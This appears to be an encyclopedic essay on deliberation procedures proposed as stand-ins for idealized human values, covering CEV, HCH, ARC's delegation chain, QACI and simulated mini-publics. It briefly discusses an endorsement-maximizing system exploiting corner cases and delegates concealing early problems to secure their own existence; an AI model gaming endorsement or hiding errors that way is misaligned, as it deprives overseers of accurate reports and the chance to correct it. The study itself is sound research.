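# Finite deliberation procedures as stand-ins for idealized human values

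## The ideal that cannot be computed and the procedures proposed in its place

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to what people intend or value. But much of what people want rests on mistaken beliefs or on questions they have never thought through, and they often change their minds when they do. Some accounts of alignment therefore use a person's or group's *extrapolated values* as the standard, meaning what they would value after an idealized process of learning and reflection. The changes that would produce these values, such as more information, more time and better reasoning, make up an *idealization procedure*.

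No one can carry out an idealization procedure in full, but people can carry out a *finite procedure*, which is a deliberation with fixed participants, fixed rules and a stopping point. For example, a few hundred randomly chosen citizens can discuss energy policy for a weekend, or two AI systems can argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Advocates sometimes present the result as a stand-in for the answer that ideal reflection would give. But nobody has the ideal answer to compare it with, so we can't tell whether the procedure moved people toward that answer or away from it, or whether another week of talk would have helped.

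### Coherent extrapolated volition

In everyday life, people extrapolate each other's wishes so easily that they hardly notice doing it. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, gives the example of someone who asks a friend for orange juice from the refrigerator. The friend finds no orange juice but sees lemonade and brings that, guessing that the person would have asked for it had they known what was there. The guess could be wrong, but the person who asked is in the next room and can complain.

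In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) extended the same idea to humanity as a whole. He wanted a goal for a superintelligent AI that would not lock in its programmers' moral opinions. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. In the sense that matters for helping him, Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks him what the code of a friendly AI should look like. Fred would need years of education to answer. Different educations would lead him to write different code, and the present Fred might not recognize any of the people he could become. Fred can look inside the boxes to check his choice, but no one is in a position to confirm his answer about the AI.

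Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is that the AI should begin by working out what humanity would wish under a list of conditions. Several of these conditions change the people themselves. They would have known more and "thought faster", which Yudkowsky extends to thinking better. For example, someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would see a simple way to do it if given another week. People would also be "more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, but believes that hatred never justifies killing. Fred's wish does not count if he would be horrified at it once his hatred had faded. Finally, people would have "grown up farther together", because Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate the person someone would become alone in a padded cell.

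The AI acts on the result where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges" and people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere", and elsewhere it leaves options open. The extrapolation must also proceed as people would wish it to, and they must be able to rewrite it or throw it out.

Coherence extends the theory from individuals to humanity. Yudkowsky defines it as strong agreement between many extrapolated individual wishes, with no strong disagreement against it. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a weak, self-contradictory preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 percent. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone might want no AI to turn them into paperclips but never agree about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the paperclips and leave the pizza alone. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might turn out not to want anything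 coherent, in which case the attempt should fail visibly and safely. Others doubt the framing. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume a coherent endpoint, and *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects CEV as not very useful.

### Why nobody can compute it

More computing power would not be enough to carry out the idealization procedure, partly because the procedure has no stopping point. In Arbital's version, people know everything the AI knows and consider all the arguments. No one has a list of all the arguments, and thinking about some of them produces others, so someone has to choose where any actual run stops.

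There is also no agreed rule for extrapolating. Yudkowsky described a process that takes in knowledge of Fred's brain, does "something complicated", and outputs what Fred would want. He acknowledged that calling the output "what Fred would want" proves nothing, since the same label could be attached to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. Arbital acknowledges that even "know more" is value-laden. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that preferences come in layers, across different time horizons and levels of abstraction, and that interaction partly creates them, so it is unclear which layer should have authority. A smoker may want a cigarette, want to quit, and want to stop fretting about health, and an extrapolation could start from any of the three. The endpoint may also vary with the order, framing or company in which someone meets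 the same considerations (*path dependence*), in which case the rule has to pick an order too.

The last obstacle is that no one has a model of a person that could run for years of simulated reflection. Yudkowsky wanted to approximate the opinions a mind would hold if someone inserted new knowledge into it, had it think for a year, and let it grow up for fifty years. He thought a perfect simulation was impossible with any amount of computing power, because of quantum randomness. He also worried that a simulation might have to be so detailed that it became a person itself, and that a ban on such simulations would limit how accurate the predictions could be. Language models now imitate people in conversation, but nobody has compared such an imitation with fifty years of a real person's reflection.

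Yudkowsky argued that the extrapolation need not be perfect. A population may be easier to predict than an individual. An approximate extrapolation might give 99 percent confidence that a perfect one would show between 78 and 82 percent of people agreeing with some proposition. He speculated that, for emergency help, even crude guesses from very little information might get some things right. Anyone who offers a finite procedure as an approximation of the ideal is relying on some version of this hope. But the 99 percent can't be checked the way weather forecasters check their confidence, by comparing old forecasts with the weather that followed, because there are no past results of ideal reflection.

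### What this does to a check on an AI's goals

The same problem arises in testing whether an AI has the right goals. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that alignment can be tested only against a target that someone fixed beforehand, not one inferred from results. Suppose an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. It would have looked aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time, but if transformers later contributed to severe harm, a purely retrospective test would relabel it as misaligned. Developers can write down a target for a narrow task, such as a list of approved actions, but they can't do this for extrapolated values, so an auditor has nothing to compare the AI's goals with.

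Checking whether the answer looks right can catch gross errors. Arbital recommends one such check, which treats the method as probably at fault if an extrapolation finds no coherent wish to avoid death by paperclip machine. But the check quickly becomes less reliable with repeated use. The same entry warns that after a dozen failed attempts, the attempt that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. More fundamentally, people can recognize a wrong answer only where they already have a good idea of the right one, and extrapolation adds least on those questions.

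In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) object that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) requires solving the whole extrapolation problem. They would rather avoid that problem by holding AI systems to competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, each of which can be measured against something outside human preference. But they also recognize a wide range of value tradeoffs, such as growth against conservation, where no external benchmark settles who is right. For these tradeoffs, a finite procedure could only be a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for a target that no one can measure directly.

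### Five procedures that people can finish

A *deliberative poll* surveys a random sample of the public before and after they deliberate. Between the surveys, participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with trained moderators, and question competing experts and politicians, typically over a weekend (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *What is Deliberative Polling®?*). Some polls add a control group that answers the questions without deliberating. James Fishkin devised the method in 1988, and organizers have since run it more than 150 times.

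A *citizens' assembly* also starts with a lottery but ends in joint recommendations. According to DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, its members spend significant time learning and deliberating to find common ground. The OECD, an intergovernmental policy organization, describes a two-stage lottery in which organizers invite a very large random group, then draw again from the volunteers so that the members broadly resemble the public. Political scientists call small bodies of this kind *mini-publics*.

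An *AI mediator* is a language model that reads the opinions of a group's members and drafts statements they might all accept. The members judge the drafts, and the model can try again. Kazeev and Phan cite an early example from 2022, in which Bakker and colleagues trained language models to find agreement among people with diverse preferences.

*Amplification* answers a hard question by splitting it into small parts and giving each to a separate copy of a human or a model. The combined answer is meant to be better than any single copy could produce.

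In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, who picks the winner. Debate relies on the assumption that a judge who could not find a flaw alone can recognize one when an opponent points it out. The OECD would not count this as deliberation, because it reserves that word for the search for common ground, as distinct from contests that someone tries to win.

### Three claims made for them

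Advocates claim three different things for procedures like these, and a procedure could make good on one while failing the others.

The most ambitious claim is that the procedure approximates the ideal. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, the changes of opinion in a deliberative poll represent the conclusions the public would reach if people could become more informed and engaged. The lab's *America in One Room* project was meant to determine what Americans "would really think" under good conditions. This is a short extrapolation. A poll could be a good guide to what the public would conclude after one well-run weekend and still be a poor guide to what it would conclude after ten years. It is also hard to tell whether a change of opinion is an improvement. The lab reports that in a 2007 poll in Sofia on policies toward the Roma, the share agreeing that Roma should live in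 separate neighborhoods fell from 43 to 21 percent, while the share agreeing that Roma neighborhoods breed crime and disease rose from 60 to 69 percent. Many readers will be sure that only the first change was progress, but they are judging by their own values and could not learn this from the before-and-after figures.

A different claim is that the procedure confers legitimacy, whether or not an ideal answer exists. Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true ones. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, argue that proof that certain constraints on an AI were objectively correct would justify imposing them, but that no such proof is available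 because reasonable people disagree about values and about whether correct answers exist. A political justification is supposed to take the place of such a proof by giving everyone affected by the constraints a say in them.

None of this makes the outcome accurate. Majorities have endorsed exclusionary norms, as Kazeev and Phan point out, and a legitimate process can still produce bad norms. Großmann grants that a fair process is a more plausible target than a single correct value system, but notes that someone then has to define fairness. Agreeing on a procedure also leaves other sources of misalignment in place, according to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026).

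The remaining claim is that the procedure is a safe first step, open to revision. Yudkowsky made this claim for coherent extrapolated volition, which he called an "initial dynamic" meant to find out what solution people want. He preferred a collective process to one that grants each individual's wishes because humanity could decide to move from the collective version to the individual one, but not back. He also considered a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

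*Legitimate Deliberation*, an online essay that proposes a variation on CEV, relies on a similar hope that good reasoning has a basin of attraction, meaning that reasoners who start out approximately sound would notice and repair their errors and so converge on sound reasoning. The essay treats people's endorsement of some reasoning as a proxy for its soundness, and warns that a system built to maximize endorsement would probably exploit corner cases in how people give it. One commenter doubts that there is a single basin, since slightly different versions of a method could converge to different things. Taken on its own, the safe-first-step claim allows the first answer to be inaccurate, but it requires people to be able to detect mistakes and correct them before anyone does something irreversible.

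### Agreement, stability and convergence

*Agreement* is a relation among participants at one moment. Assemblies usually aim for what the OECD calls "rough consensus", a proposal that a large proportion of members can at least live with. Members may accept such a proposal because the arguments persuaded them, or because the wording is vague or time is running out.

*Stability* means that answers have stopped changing. A group can be stable while its members still disagree, as when two camps hold fixed, opposing views. It can also agree without being stable, because a new fact may later change everyone's mind.

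A deliberation *converges* if its answers approach a fixed endpoint as it continues. Formally, if x(n) is the answer after n rounds, there must be some endpoint x\* such that, for any positive threshold, the distance between x(n) and x\* eventually drops below the threshold and stays there. Changes that shrink from round to round do not guarantee convergence. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on grows by ever smaller steps, yet it eventually passes any given number. Observers of a real deliberation see only a finite number of rounds, so the most they can observe directly is stability.

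CEV has separate conditions for coherence, which is agreement between people's wishes, and convergence, which is the extrapolation arriving somewhere predictable despite the decisions humanity has not yet made. People often confuse the two. Even convergence would not make the endpoint unique. Yudkowsky allowed that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different endpoints, each optimal by its own criterion, and he was content with that so long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. This is less satisfactory for someone who wants to use one of those endpoints to check an AI's goals.

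### How the kinds of evidence differ

A procedure is *reliable* if repeated runs give the same answer, and *valid* if its answer is the one people set it up to find. Anyone who can pay to run the procedure again can test its reliability. Validity is harder to test, because a direct test requires already knowing the correct answer.

Philosophical arguments can show that an ideal is ambiguous or that reflection might have several endpoints, but not how often actual groups diverge. A theorem establishes what follows from its assumptions, for instance that everyone reports honestly and updates beliefs by the rules of probability, but not whether people or language models satisfy them. In a simulation, the programmer decides what the best outcome is and can measure how far the simulated group ends up from it, though the simulated deliberators are only as realistic as the programmer makes them.

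Experiments on questions with known answers let researchers observe whether real people or AI systems move toward the truth or away from it. Applying the results to values requires assuming that discussion works the same way on a moral question as on a logic puzzle. Experiments on value questions avoid that assumption but have no known answers to check against, so researchers measure how far opinions moved, whether groups agreed, and whether separate groups reached the same conclusion. Field observation of assemblies and consultations includes the politicians, deadlines and budgets that laboratory experiments leave out. However, it seldom has a control group, and a government that adopts an assembly's recommendations may have done so because they were convenient.

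## Proposals that define human values by a specified deliberation

Yudkowsky's account of CEV does not specify how an AI would get from knowledge of a person to what that person would want. Several researchers have tried to fill this gap by describing a specific deliberation and defining the AI's goal as whatever that deliberation would produce. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general approach *indirect normativity*. According to *Indirect normativity*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, this means specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions, instead of stating them directly.

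Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world w, a number for how desirable w is, as how good a person would judge w to be "after an idealized process of reflection". The definition doesn't specify this process, so turning it into a goal for a machine requires someone to decide who reflects, with what help, for how long, and what they produce at the end.

### One simulated person and an unlimited computer

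In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012) gave what he believed was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results. As he summarized it in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, the proposal is to put an emulation of a human (a computer model detailed enough to behave as that person would) in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources, and to adopt whatever values the emulation eventually decides on.

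Two mathematical definitions specify the deliberation. The first defines a particular person's brain as the model that an exhaustive search would find to explain a set of brain scans. The second defines an idealized computer, such as a version of Python with unlimited memory. The person works at this computer and eventually outputs a utility function. In Christiano's version, the output is just a number, which the AI tries to maximize. The number can depend on the AI's behavior because the person may write a program that simulates the AI and scores what it does.

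One reader objected that someone locked in a box for life with a single moral question might become mentally ill, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power would probably first build pleasant surroundings, and could then create a community of collaborators from copies of themselves, emulations of other people, or people found in simulations of worlds like Earth.

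The deliberation has no limit on time or number of steps, because Christiano wanted the person to be able to run programs that need arbitrarily large amounts of computation. But if the person accidentally starts a program that never finishes, the deliberation produces no answer. An automatic cutoff could stop ordinary programs after, say, a million years. The person would still need a way to override it for longer computations, and there is no general method for telling in advance which programs will finish.

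Christiano would let the reflection continue long enough that people expect it to have converged adequately. This forecast might be reasonable, but nobody will see the reflection run, so nobody will observe whether it converges or even stabilizes. The forecast also assumes that there is an endpoint, which some philosophers dispute.

Nobody could run this program, but the AI needs only well-founded beliefs about what the program would output, much as someone who can't predict any of the moves can still be confident that a chess grandmaster would beat a beginner. In Christiano's example, people already suspect that the simulated person would judge torture to be bad, so an AI that can follow any reasoning people can would know to avoid torture.

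Another reader doubted that an AI could follow this reasoning. Suppose the programmers give the AI a cryptographic hash of the brain scans instead of the scans themselves. A hash is a scrambled code that identifies the data but can't feasibly be turned back into it. The definition now begins with a brute-force search for the scans and is otherwise the same. It still picks out the same person, and people can still say that this person would condemn torture, but the AI can't work this out from the definition because it can't recover the scans. One possible reply is for the AI to use people's models of one another, or to ask people directly. The reader wondered what it would ask, since nobody knows how to define torture formally. The example shows that a definition can be mathematically exact and still give an AI almost no guidance.

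Even a perfect prediction of the output might be a poor guide to anyone's values. Readers worried that the person's first decisions about their surroundings would influence all the later ones, or that someone in complete control of their world would drift into pursuing pleasure and put off the question indefinitely. The simulated people might also be selfish and direct the AI to look after them instead of biological humans. Christiano himself raised the problem that anyone who found an apparently infinite computer would realize they were in a hypothetical situation, and might then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

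He did not recommend building it. "You wouldn't want to run an AI with the values I lay out," he wrote, but a precise definition at least lets people state their objections concretely. He argued for delegating as much of the philosophy as possible to someone on a more relaxed schedule, so that people facing a possible catastrophe could concentrate on avoiding it.

### A tree of people consulting copies of themselves

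Amplification replaces one person thinking for a very long time with many copies who each think briefly. Training begins with a human overseeing an AI that is weaker than they are. As the AI improves, the human uses several copies of it as assistants to help oversee a more capable version. Proponents hope that the overseer always remains more capable than the system being trained, and that each version is as well aligned as the one before.

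*HCH*, short for "humans consulting HCH", is an idealized limit of this process. Imagine that Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. It is easiest to build this up from the bottom:

- HCH₀(q) is Hugh's answer to question q without a machine.
- HCHₙ(q) is Hugh's answer to q when he can put further questions to HCHₙ₋₁.
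- HCH(q) is the limit of HCHₙ(q) as n grows, if there is one.

Suppose the question is whether a town should close a bus route to pay for a clinic, and each copy of Hugh may ask three further questions. The top copy asks who would lose from the closure, who would gain from the clinic, and how to weigh the losses against the gains. Each question goes to another copy, who splits it into three more. The first of these copies might ask how many people ride the bus, how many of them could travel some other way, and what the rest would have to give up. If the tree stops there, the nine copies at the bottom answer without help, and the whole process uses 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 copies of Hugh.

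In general, let b be the number of questions each copy asks (the branching factor) and d the number of levels below the top (the depth). The number of calls is

1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (b − 1).

With three questions per copy and ten levels, this comes to 88,573 calls. If each call takes an hour, the tree contains about ten years of continuous thinking, although no copy thinks for more than an hour.

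Whether it is worth as much as ten years of one person's thinking depends on whether hard questions split into pieces that someone can answer in an hour. The task of counting bus riders splits easily, but weighing a serious loss to a few people against a small gain to many might not, if a person can judge it well only by keeping the whole situation in mind. Researchers can test whether splitting works on questions with known answers, but the town's question has no known answer. Hugh's biases are a separate problem. If he undervalues people who can't drive, so do all 88,573 copies, and adding levels will not correct the bias.

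Developers can only approximate HCH. A reader of Christiano's *Humans consulting HCH* described how they might do so with a prediction algorithm that first learns to predict the human, then at each further level learns to predict the output of the level before. Every level requires a training process, so the limit would require infinitely many. An actual tree has to stop at some depth, and the definition gives no reason to choose one depth over another. Developers could compare the answers at depths ten and eleven, but a match would show only that the answer had stopped changing.

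In another version of the text, Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, Christiano described HCH as his best precisely specified model of "a human's enlightened judgment". He also called it "a pretty problematic model" and said it had few competitors so far. One difficulty he pointed out is that the more guarded the human is, the more likely the system is to reflect that human's interests, but the less it can do. He left open whether a prudent human could achieve both safety and capability.

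### A chain of trusted successors

Christiano later helped develop a different definition at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. It appears in an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ARC's report on how to train an AI to answer factual questions honestly. The report's main example of such a question is whether a diamond is still in a vault or someone has tampered with the camera. ARC's researchers wanted to know whether honest answers to such plain questions would be enough to define a goal, even though no one today could understand everything that matters about the distant future.

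Their proposal is a chain of delegation:

1. A person considers possible versions of themselves a day from now, in the different futures that the AI could bring about. They ask the AI what happened to each. One version may have eaten, for instance, while another missed a meal.
2. They pick the version whose decisions they would most trust, called H₁. They may also pick someone else, if they think that person would decide more wisely.
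3. The AI predicts whom H₁ would pick, called H₂, then whom H₂ would pick, and so on for a long time.
4. The AI chooses its action by predicting how much the last delegate would like it.

Each person in the chain needs to understand only the next step. Later delegates are supposed to have learned enough to judge what the first person could not.

Christiano had two main reasons for moving away from the 2012 definition. First, an AI might acquire power without being able to reason about such an abstract program. The newer version relies on predictions about people and about how present actions affect the AI's later influence, which a powerful AI should find easier. Second, he worried that the 2012 person, living in circumstances unlike anyone else's, might reach bad conclusions. The new delegates live in the real world, protected by their AI, and ideally cannot tell that they have any special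 role in defining its goal.

The AI could keep people safe, gather resources on their behalf, and wait for them to work out what they want, without needing to predict the last delegate's opinions in detail. This assumes that keeping people safe is relatively easy and that they can accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait. *How is ARC planning to use ELK* says that ARC's approach is no substitute for people deciding how they want to reflect and what they value. The deliberation is therefore close to ordinary life, continued over generations.

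Small errors could still accumulate, because each delegate might choose slightly badly and fifty years of daily choices would make more than 18,000 links. ARC's researchers regard this risk as essentially inevitable, since people already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow. That is a fair reply to the objection that the chain is worse than life without it, but it is no reason to think that the chain leads to the values of ideal reflection.

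The researchers also considered manipulation too subtle for a person to notice. Suppose someone watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips, and five years later decides to devote their life to making them. Nothing in those five years looks wrong. But the person would have been indifferent beforehand between this advertisement and many others, and almost all versions of the person who saw a different one think the paperclip plan is bad. ARC tentatively proposes giving weight to what most of the equally acceptable versions conclude.

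This test of reliability gives the wrong answer in a case from the same appendix, where most possible mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad without obvious symptoms. If the AI considers many mixtures, the sane conclusion will be rare. The researchers would then make an exception for conditions closest to those in which humans have historically lived. That seems sensible, but someone then has to judge which conditions are good for thinking before comparing the results.

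Later delegates who are asked for corrections might also keep quiet about early problems, since reporting one could lead the AI to choose a future in which they never exist. Christiano acknowledged that it was unclear how to handle this.

### One day, repeated

The *question-answer counterfactual interval* (QACI), proposed by the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake, starts with a real event. An AI sends its user's computer a large file of random text. The user thinks about it for a day and sends back a file. The rest of the AI's program starts only when that file arrives.

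The AI's goal depends on what the user would have replied if the first file had contained something else. In one version, the AI imagines that the file asked for a utility function that represents human values. It predicts the user's answer and puts it into a second imagined version of the same day, with a request to improve on it. It then puts the improved answer into a third, and so on, until the user replies with an agreed phrase meaning that the work is finished, followed by a formal definition.

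Every version of the user starts with the same memories and knows what earlier versions worked out only from the file. The file can contain software as well as notes, so later versions can have better tools. Ten thousand links would add up to about 27 years of thinking by someone who never ages more than a day. This protects the user's values from boredom and old age, but it also excludes what people learn about their values by living with the results of their choices, which Yudkowsky's "grown up farther together" was meant to include. Because the real file was random, a user who opens the file and finds a readable question can infer that they are in an imagined version, as Christiano's simulated person could.

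Leake and Persson, of the research group Orthogonal, wrote the proposal out as mathematics. Much of it specifies which file, in which possible universe, the AI should imagine replacing. They consider programs that could extract the file from a complete description of the world and put another file of the same length in its place, and they give more weight to simpler and faster programs. They then search the future of the altered world for the user's answer, which is tagged with a long code to distinguish it from other text.

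The result is a score between 0 and 1 for each action open to the AI. Different ways of locating the file can lead to different scores, so the AI has to combine them even though only one person is deliberating. Leake and Persson suggest averaging the scores or using a bargaining rule, but do not choose between the two.

Letting the user decide when to stop gives the clearest stopping rule of any of these proposals, but one hasty reply can end the process too early. Suppose each version of the user has a one in a thousand chance of declaring the work finished too soon. The chance of this happening within the first thousand links is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Leake suggests that the user could ask for a more elaborate setup, such as fifty chains that start from different prompts and another chain that combines their results. If the fifty chains agreed, one hasty reply would matter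 less, but they would still share any mistakes the user tends to make that day.

### A simulated mini-public

In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023), Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, started from the more immediate problem that technology companies were mostly deciding by themselves what an AI should do by default for everyone. Leike distinguished this decision, which requires finding out what a group prefers, from fitting an AI to one person's preferences. He wanted to involve the public without replacing existing democratic institutions, and thought that people should always take part in important decisions.

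A chatbot raises far more value questions than any assembly could discuss. Leike estimated that one reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, while developers might need answers to millions of questions, some within minutes. The proposal is to train a language model to imitate the deliberation, in four steps:

1. **Collect value questions.** Workers look for chatbot conversations about politically or culturally sensitive subjects, gray areas in the company's content policy, and disputed default behavior. They leave out mathematics and other questions that do not turn on values.
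2. **Record people deliberating.** The developers hire people from varied backgrounds, who learn about a question with the help of AI assistants, discuss it and try to reach a compromise or decision. Each also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shape their views, because people in the same demographic group often disagree.
3. **Train a model to imitate them.** The model learns to continue each discussion as a particular participant would, given that person's description of their background.
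4. **Simulate new deliberations.** Copies of the model, each given a different background, discuss a new question. The system then combines their views into an answer.

The copies could talk until they find a compromise, or they could vote. Leike also considered quadratic voting, in which each additional vote on an issue uses more of a voter's credits than the last, so a minority can win on an issue it cares about intensely. A simulation can prevent the illicit vote trading that might occur among real voters. Leike calculated that, at early 2023 prices, a dollar would pay for a discussion that would take people tens of hours. A user who disagreed with a chatbot's answer could press a button to start such a deliberation, then read it or join in.

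Leike suggested three ways to measure how well the model imitates the deliberation. The first is validation loss, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text it has not trained on. It mostly reflects word choice, which hardly matters here. The second is to ask the recorded participants how faithfully the model represents their values and how they deliberate. The third is to compare the simulation's decisions with those of a real mini-public on the same questions, which Leike considered closest to what matters and the most expensive.

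But the real mini-public is itself only a proxy for extrapolated values, so the simulation is a proxy for a proxy. Suppose a simulation agrees with real mini-publics on 95 percent of yes-or-no questions, and the mini-publics agree with ideal reflection on 70 percent. The simulation would then agree with ideal reflection on between 65 and 75 percent. If developers perfected the imitation, the figure would be exactly 70 percent. Leike's main measure compares the simulation only with real mini-publics, so the score could improve while the simulation moved further from the ideal.

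Leike would also rerun the simulation with participants from different backgrounds and with different ways of combining their views. Changing the participants would show how much the decision depends on who takes part. Researchers could rerun the simulation thousands of times, which would be too expensive with real assemblies. Repetition measures reliability, but the result could be consistent and still wrong if the model has learned the same stereotype about many kinds of people, or if it compromises more readily than they would. Leike therefore wanted continuing checks against real people. These checks work best when people with the simulated backgrounds can be asked to deliberate, so they are weakest for the imaginary participants who would make the simulation more diverse than its training data.

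Leike presented the proposal as a concrete step toward CEV using existing language models, but its stated aim is to represent the values people have now. CEV would require the simulated people to revise their views over time, as humanity might after intellectual and moral progress. Leike would instead wait for real people to change their minds and then record new deliberations. This keeps the system tied to something researchers can observe, but limits moral progress to human speed.

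The same tension comes up when Leike considers making the simulated participants more intelligent. Difficult questions may require more expertise than the recorded people had, but education and critical thinking tend to change people's values. If a better-informed simulation disagrees with the real mini-public, developers can't tell from the disagreement whether the simulation has reasoned further or no longer represents anyone.

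The table includes ARC's chain alongside the four original proposals. Leike's proposal is the only one whose main check researchers could carry out in full, and it is also meant to go the least far beyond people's present values.

| Proposal | Participants | Duration | Stopping rule | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's 2012 definition | One simulated person, and any community they create | Unlimited | The person produces an output, after enough time that people expect convergence | No check of the full run; people can only reason about what the output would be |
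| HCH | Copies of one person, arranged in a tree | A short time for each copy; the total grows with the tree | A chosen depth in practice; none in the ideal | Compare different depths, and test the method on questions with known answers |
| ARC's delegation chain | Future versions of a person, or others they trust | One day per link in the basic example, over a long chain | No fixed length | Compare versions that began in equally acceptable circumstances |
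| QACI | One user, in many imagined versions of the same day | One day per link | The user declares the answer finished | Compare chains that begin with different prompts |
| Leike's simulated mini-public | Copies of a language model, each given a different background | Minutes or hours | A compromise or a vote | Compare decisions with a real mini-public, and run it again with different participants |

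## Philosophical arguments about whether reflection has a single endpoint

A finite procedure can approximate ideal reflection only if ideal reflection has an endpoint. Christiano's simulated person and ARC's chain of delegates would each produce an answer, but philosophers have argued for decades about whether equally reasonable reflection could produce a different one.

Much of the dispute concerns the view that a person's good is whatever they would want if they were better informed or otherwise improved. On this view, the improved person's attitudes make something good for the actual person, rather than merely indicating that it is good. So if several improved versions of a person would want different things, there may be no single answer to what is good for that person.

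### Whether one person could know enough

The best-known version of this view, the full information account, gives the improved person complete knowledge of every life open to them, including how each would feel from the inside. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who let people acquainted with two options decide which was better. The account explains why someone who has never tasted pineapple, and has no desire to, might still benefit from trying it.

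David Sobel argued against the account in 1994, using the first kiss as one of his examples. A person's first kiss could happen in many ways, and a fully informed advisor should know what each would be like. But an advisor who has already experienced several of them can't experience another as a first kiss.

Amnesia might help, since the advisor could live one life, forget it, live the next, and get all the memories back at the end. Sobel thought this would fail, for reasons explained in an online essay by the pseudonymous crazy88 and a coauthor that applies his objections to CEV. Remembering a life alongside countless others is very different from living it, so the advisor may misjudge it. The advisor might also go mad, or might see the actual person's life as most people would see their own after severe brain damage and conclude that the person would be better off dead. People's outlooks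 also change over time, so the informed version of a person at thirty may give advice that conflicts with that of the informed version at sixty.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the idea of an idealized advisor might not be coherent. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Unlike choosing licorice ice cream over peach, which leaves a person's tastes unchanged, choosing one of these lives means deciding which sensibilities to develop. It takes a certain kind of person to appreciate either life fully, and an advisor who could appreciate both would be so changeable that they had no personality of their own with which to prefer one. Rosati also doubted that people would care what the advisor wanted. For example, a man without empathy might be unmoved to learn that an empathetic version of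 him would stop pointing out his friends' faults.

Norlin replied that Rosati had shown only that the advisor is hard to imagine, not that the advisor is impossible. He suggested that she might accept an account in which full information means everything that the particular person can know. Rosati had also objected that the full-information account identifies people with their current motivations, even though their ideals may conflict with those motivations. Beaulieu answers in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that people's ideals are part of their motivations.

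As gwern points out in *Against utilitarianism*, Sobel's argument also depends on the premise that the advisor must never make a mistake. Some defenders of the account drop this premise. Stephen Campbell, for example, has the advisor compare lives in pairs and accepts a ranking that is accurate but imprecise, as people do when they rank ice cream flavors. This makes the advisor more plausible but doesn't resolve conflicting advice. If the informed versions of a person at thirty and sixty disagree and neither has made a mistake, there is no correct ranking that an imprecise ranking could approximate.

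To address that problem, crazy88 and the coauthor suggest a parliament, an idea they take from Bostrom. An AI would simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and these versions would vote and trade with one another. Nobody would need amnesia, but no member would have lived every life, and if most of the paths lead to madness, a randomly chosen parliament would be mostly mad. They defend the parliament as a way for an AI to estimate someone's values well enough, not as a definition of those values.

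A parliament can reach a decision without there being a single answer behind it. Suppose three versions of someone vote on whether that person should become a monk, a parent or a sailor:

- Version 1 ranks them monk, parent, sailor.
- Version 2 ranks them parent, sailor, monk.
- Version 3 ranks them sailor, monk, parent.

Two of the three versions prefer monk to parent, two prefer parent to sailor, and two prefer sailor to monk. If they first vote between monk and parent and then put the winner against sailor, sailor wins. If they start with parent and sailor, monk wins, and if they start with sailor and monk, parent wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore determines which life wins. Trading might settle the matter if some versions care more than others, but there is no agreed way to compare how strongly they care.

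### Why improve people's desires at all

In 2005, David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that desires determine what is good should prefer informed desires to actual ones. Sobel quotes his analogy with a watch. Checking that a watch's batteries are charged makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch tracks it better. But if the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct and there would be no reason to check. Similarly, better-informed people may be more likely to find the truth about value if that truth is independent of their attitudes, but if their attitudes create value, it is unclear what improving them is for. Enoch thought philosophers had turned to informed desires because actual desires gave implausible answers, and he considered this ad hoc.

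His challenge also applies to the organizers of deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies. If they believe there is no right answer for participants to find, they need some other reason to provide briefing materials and trained moderators.

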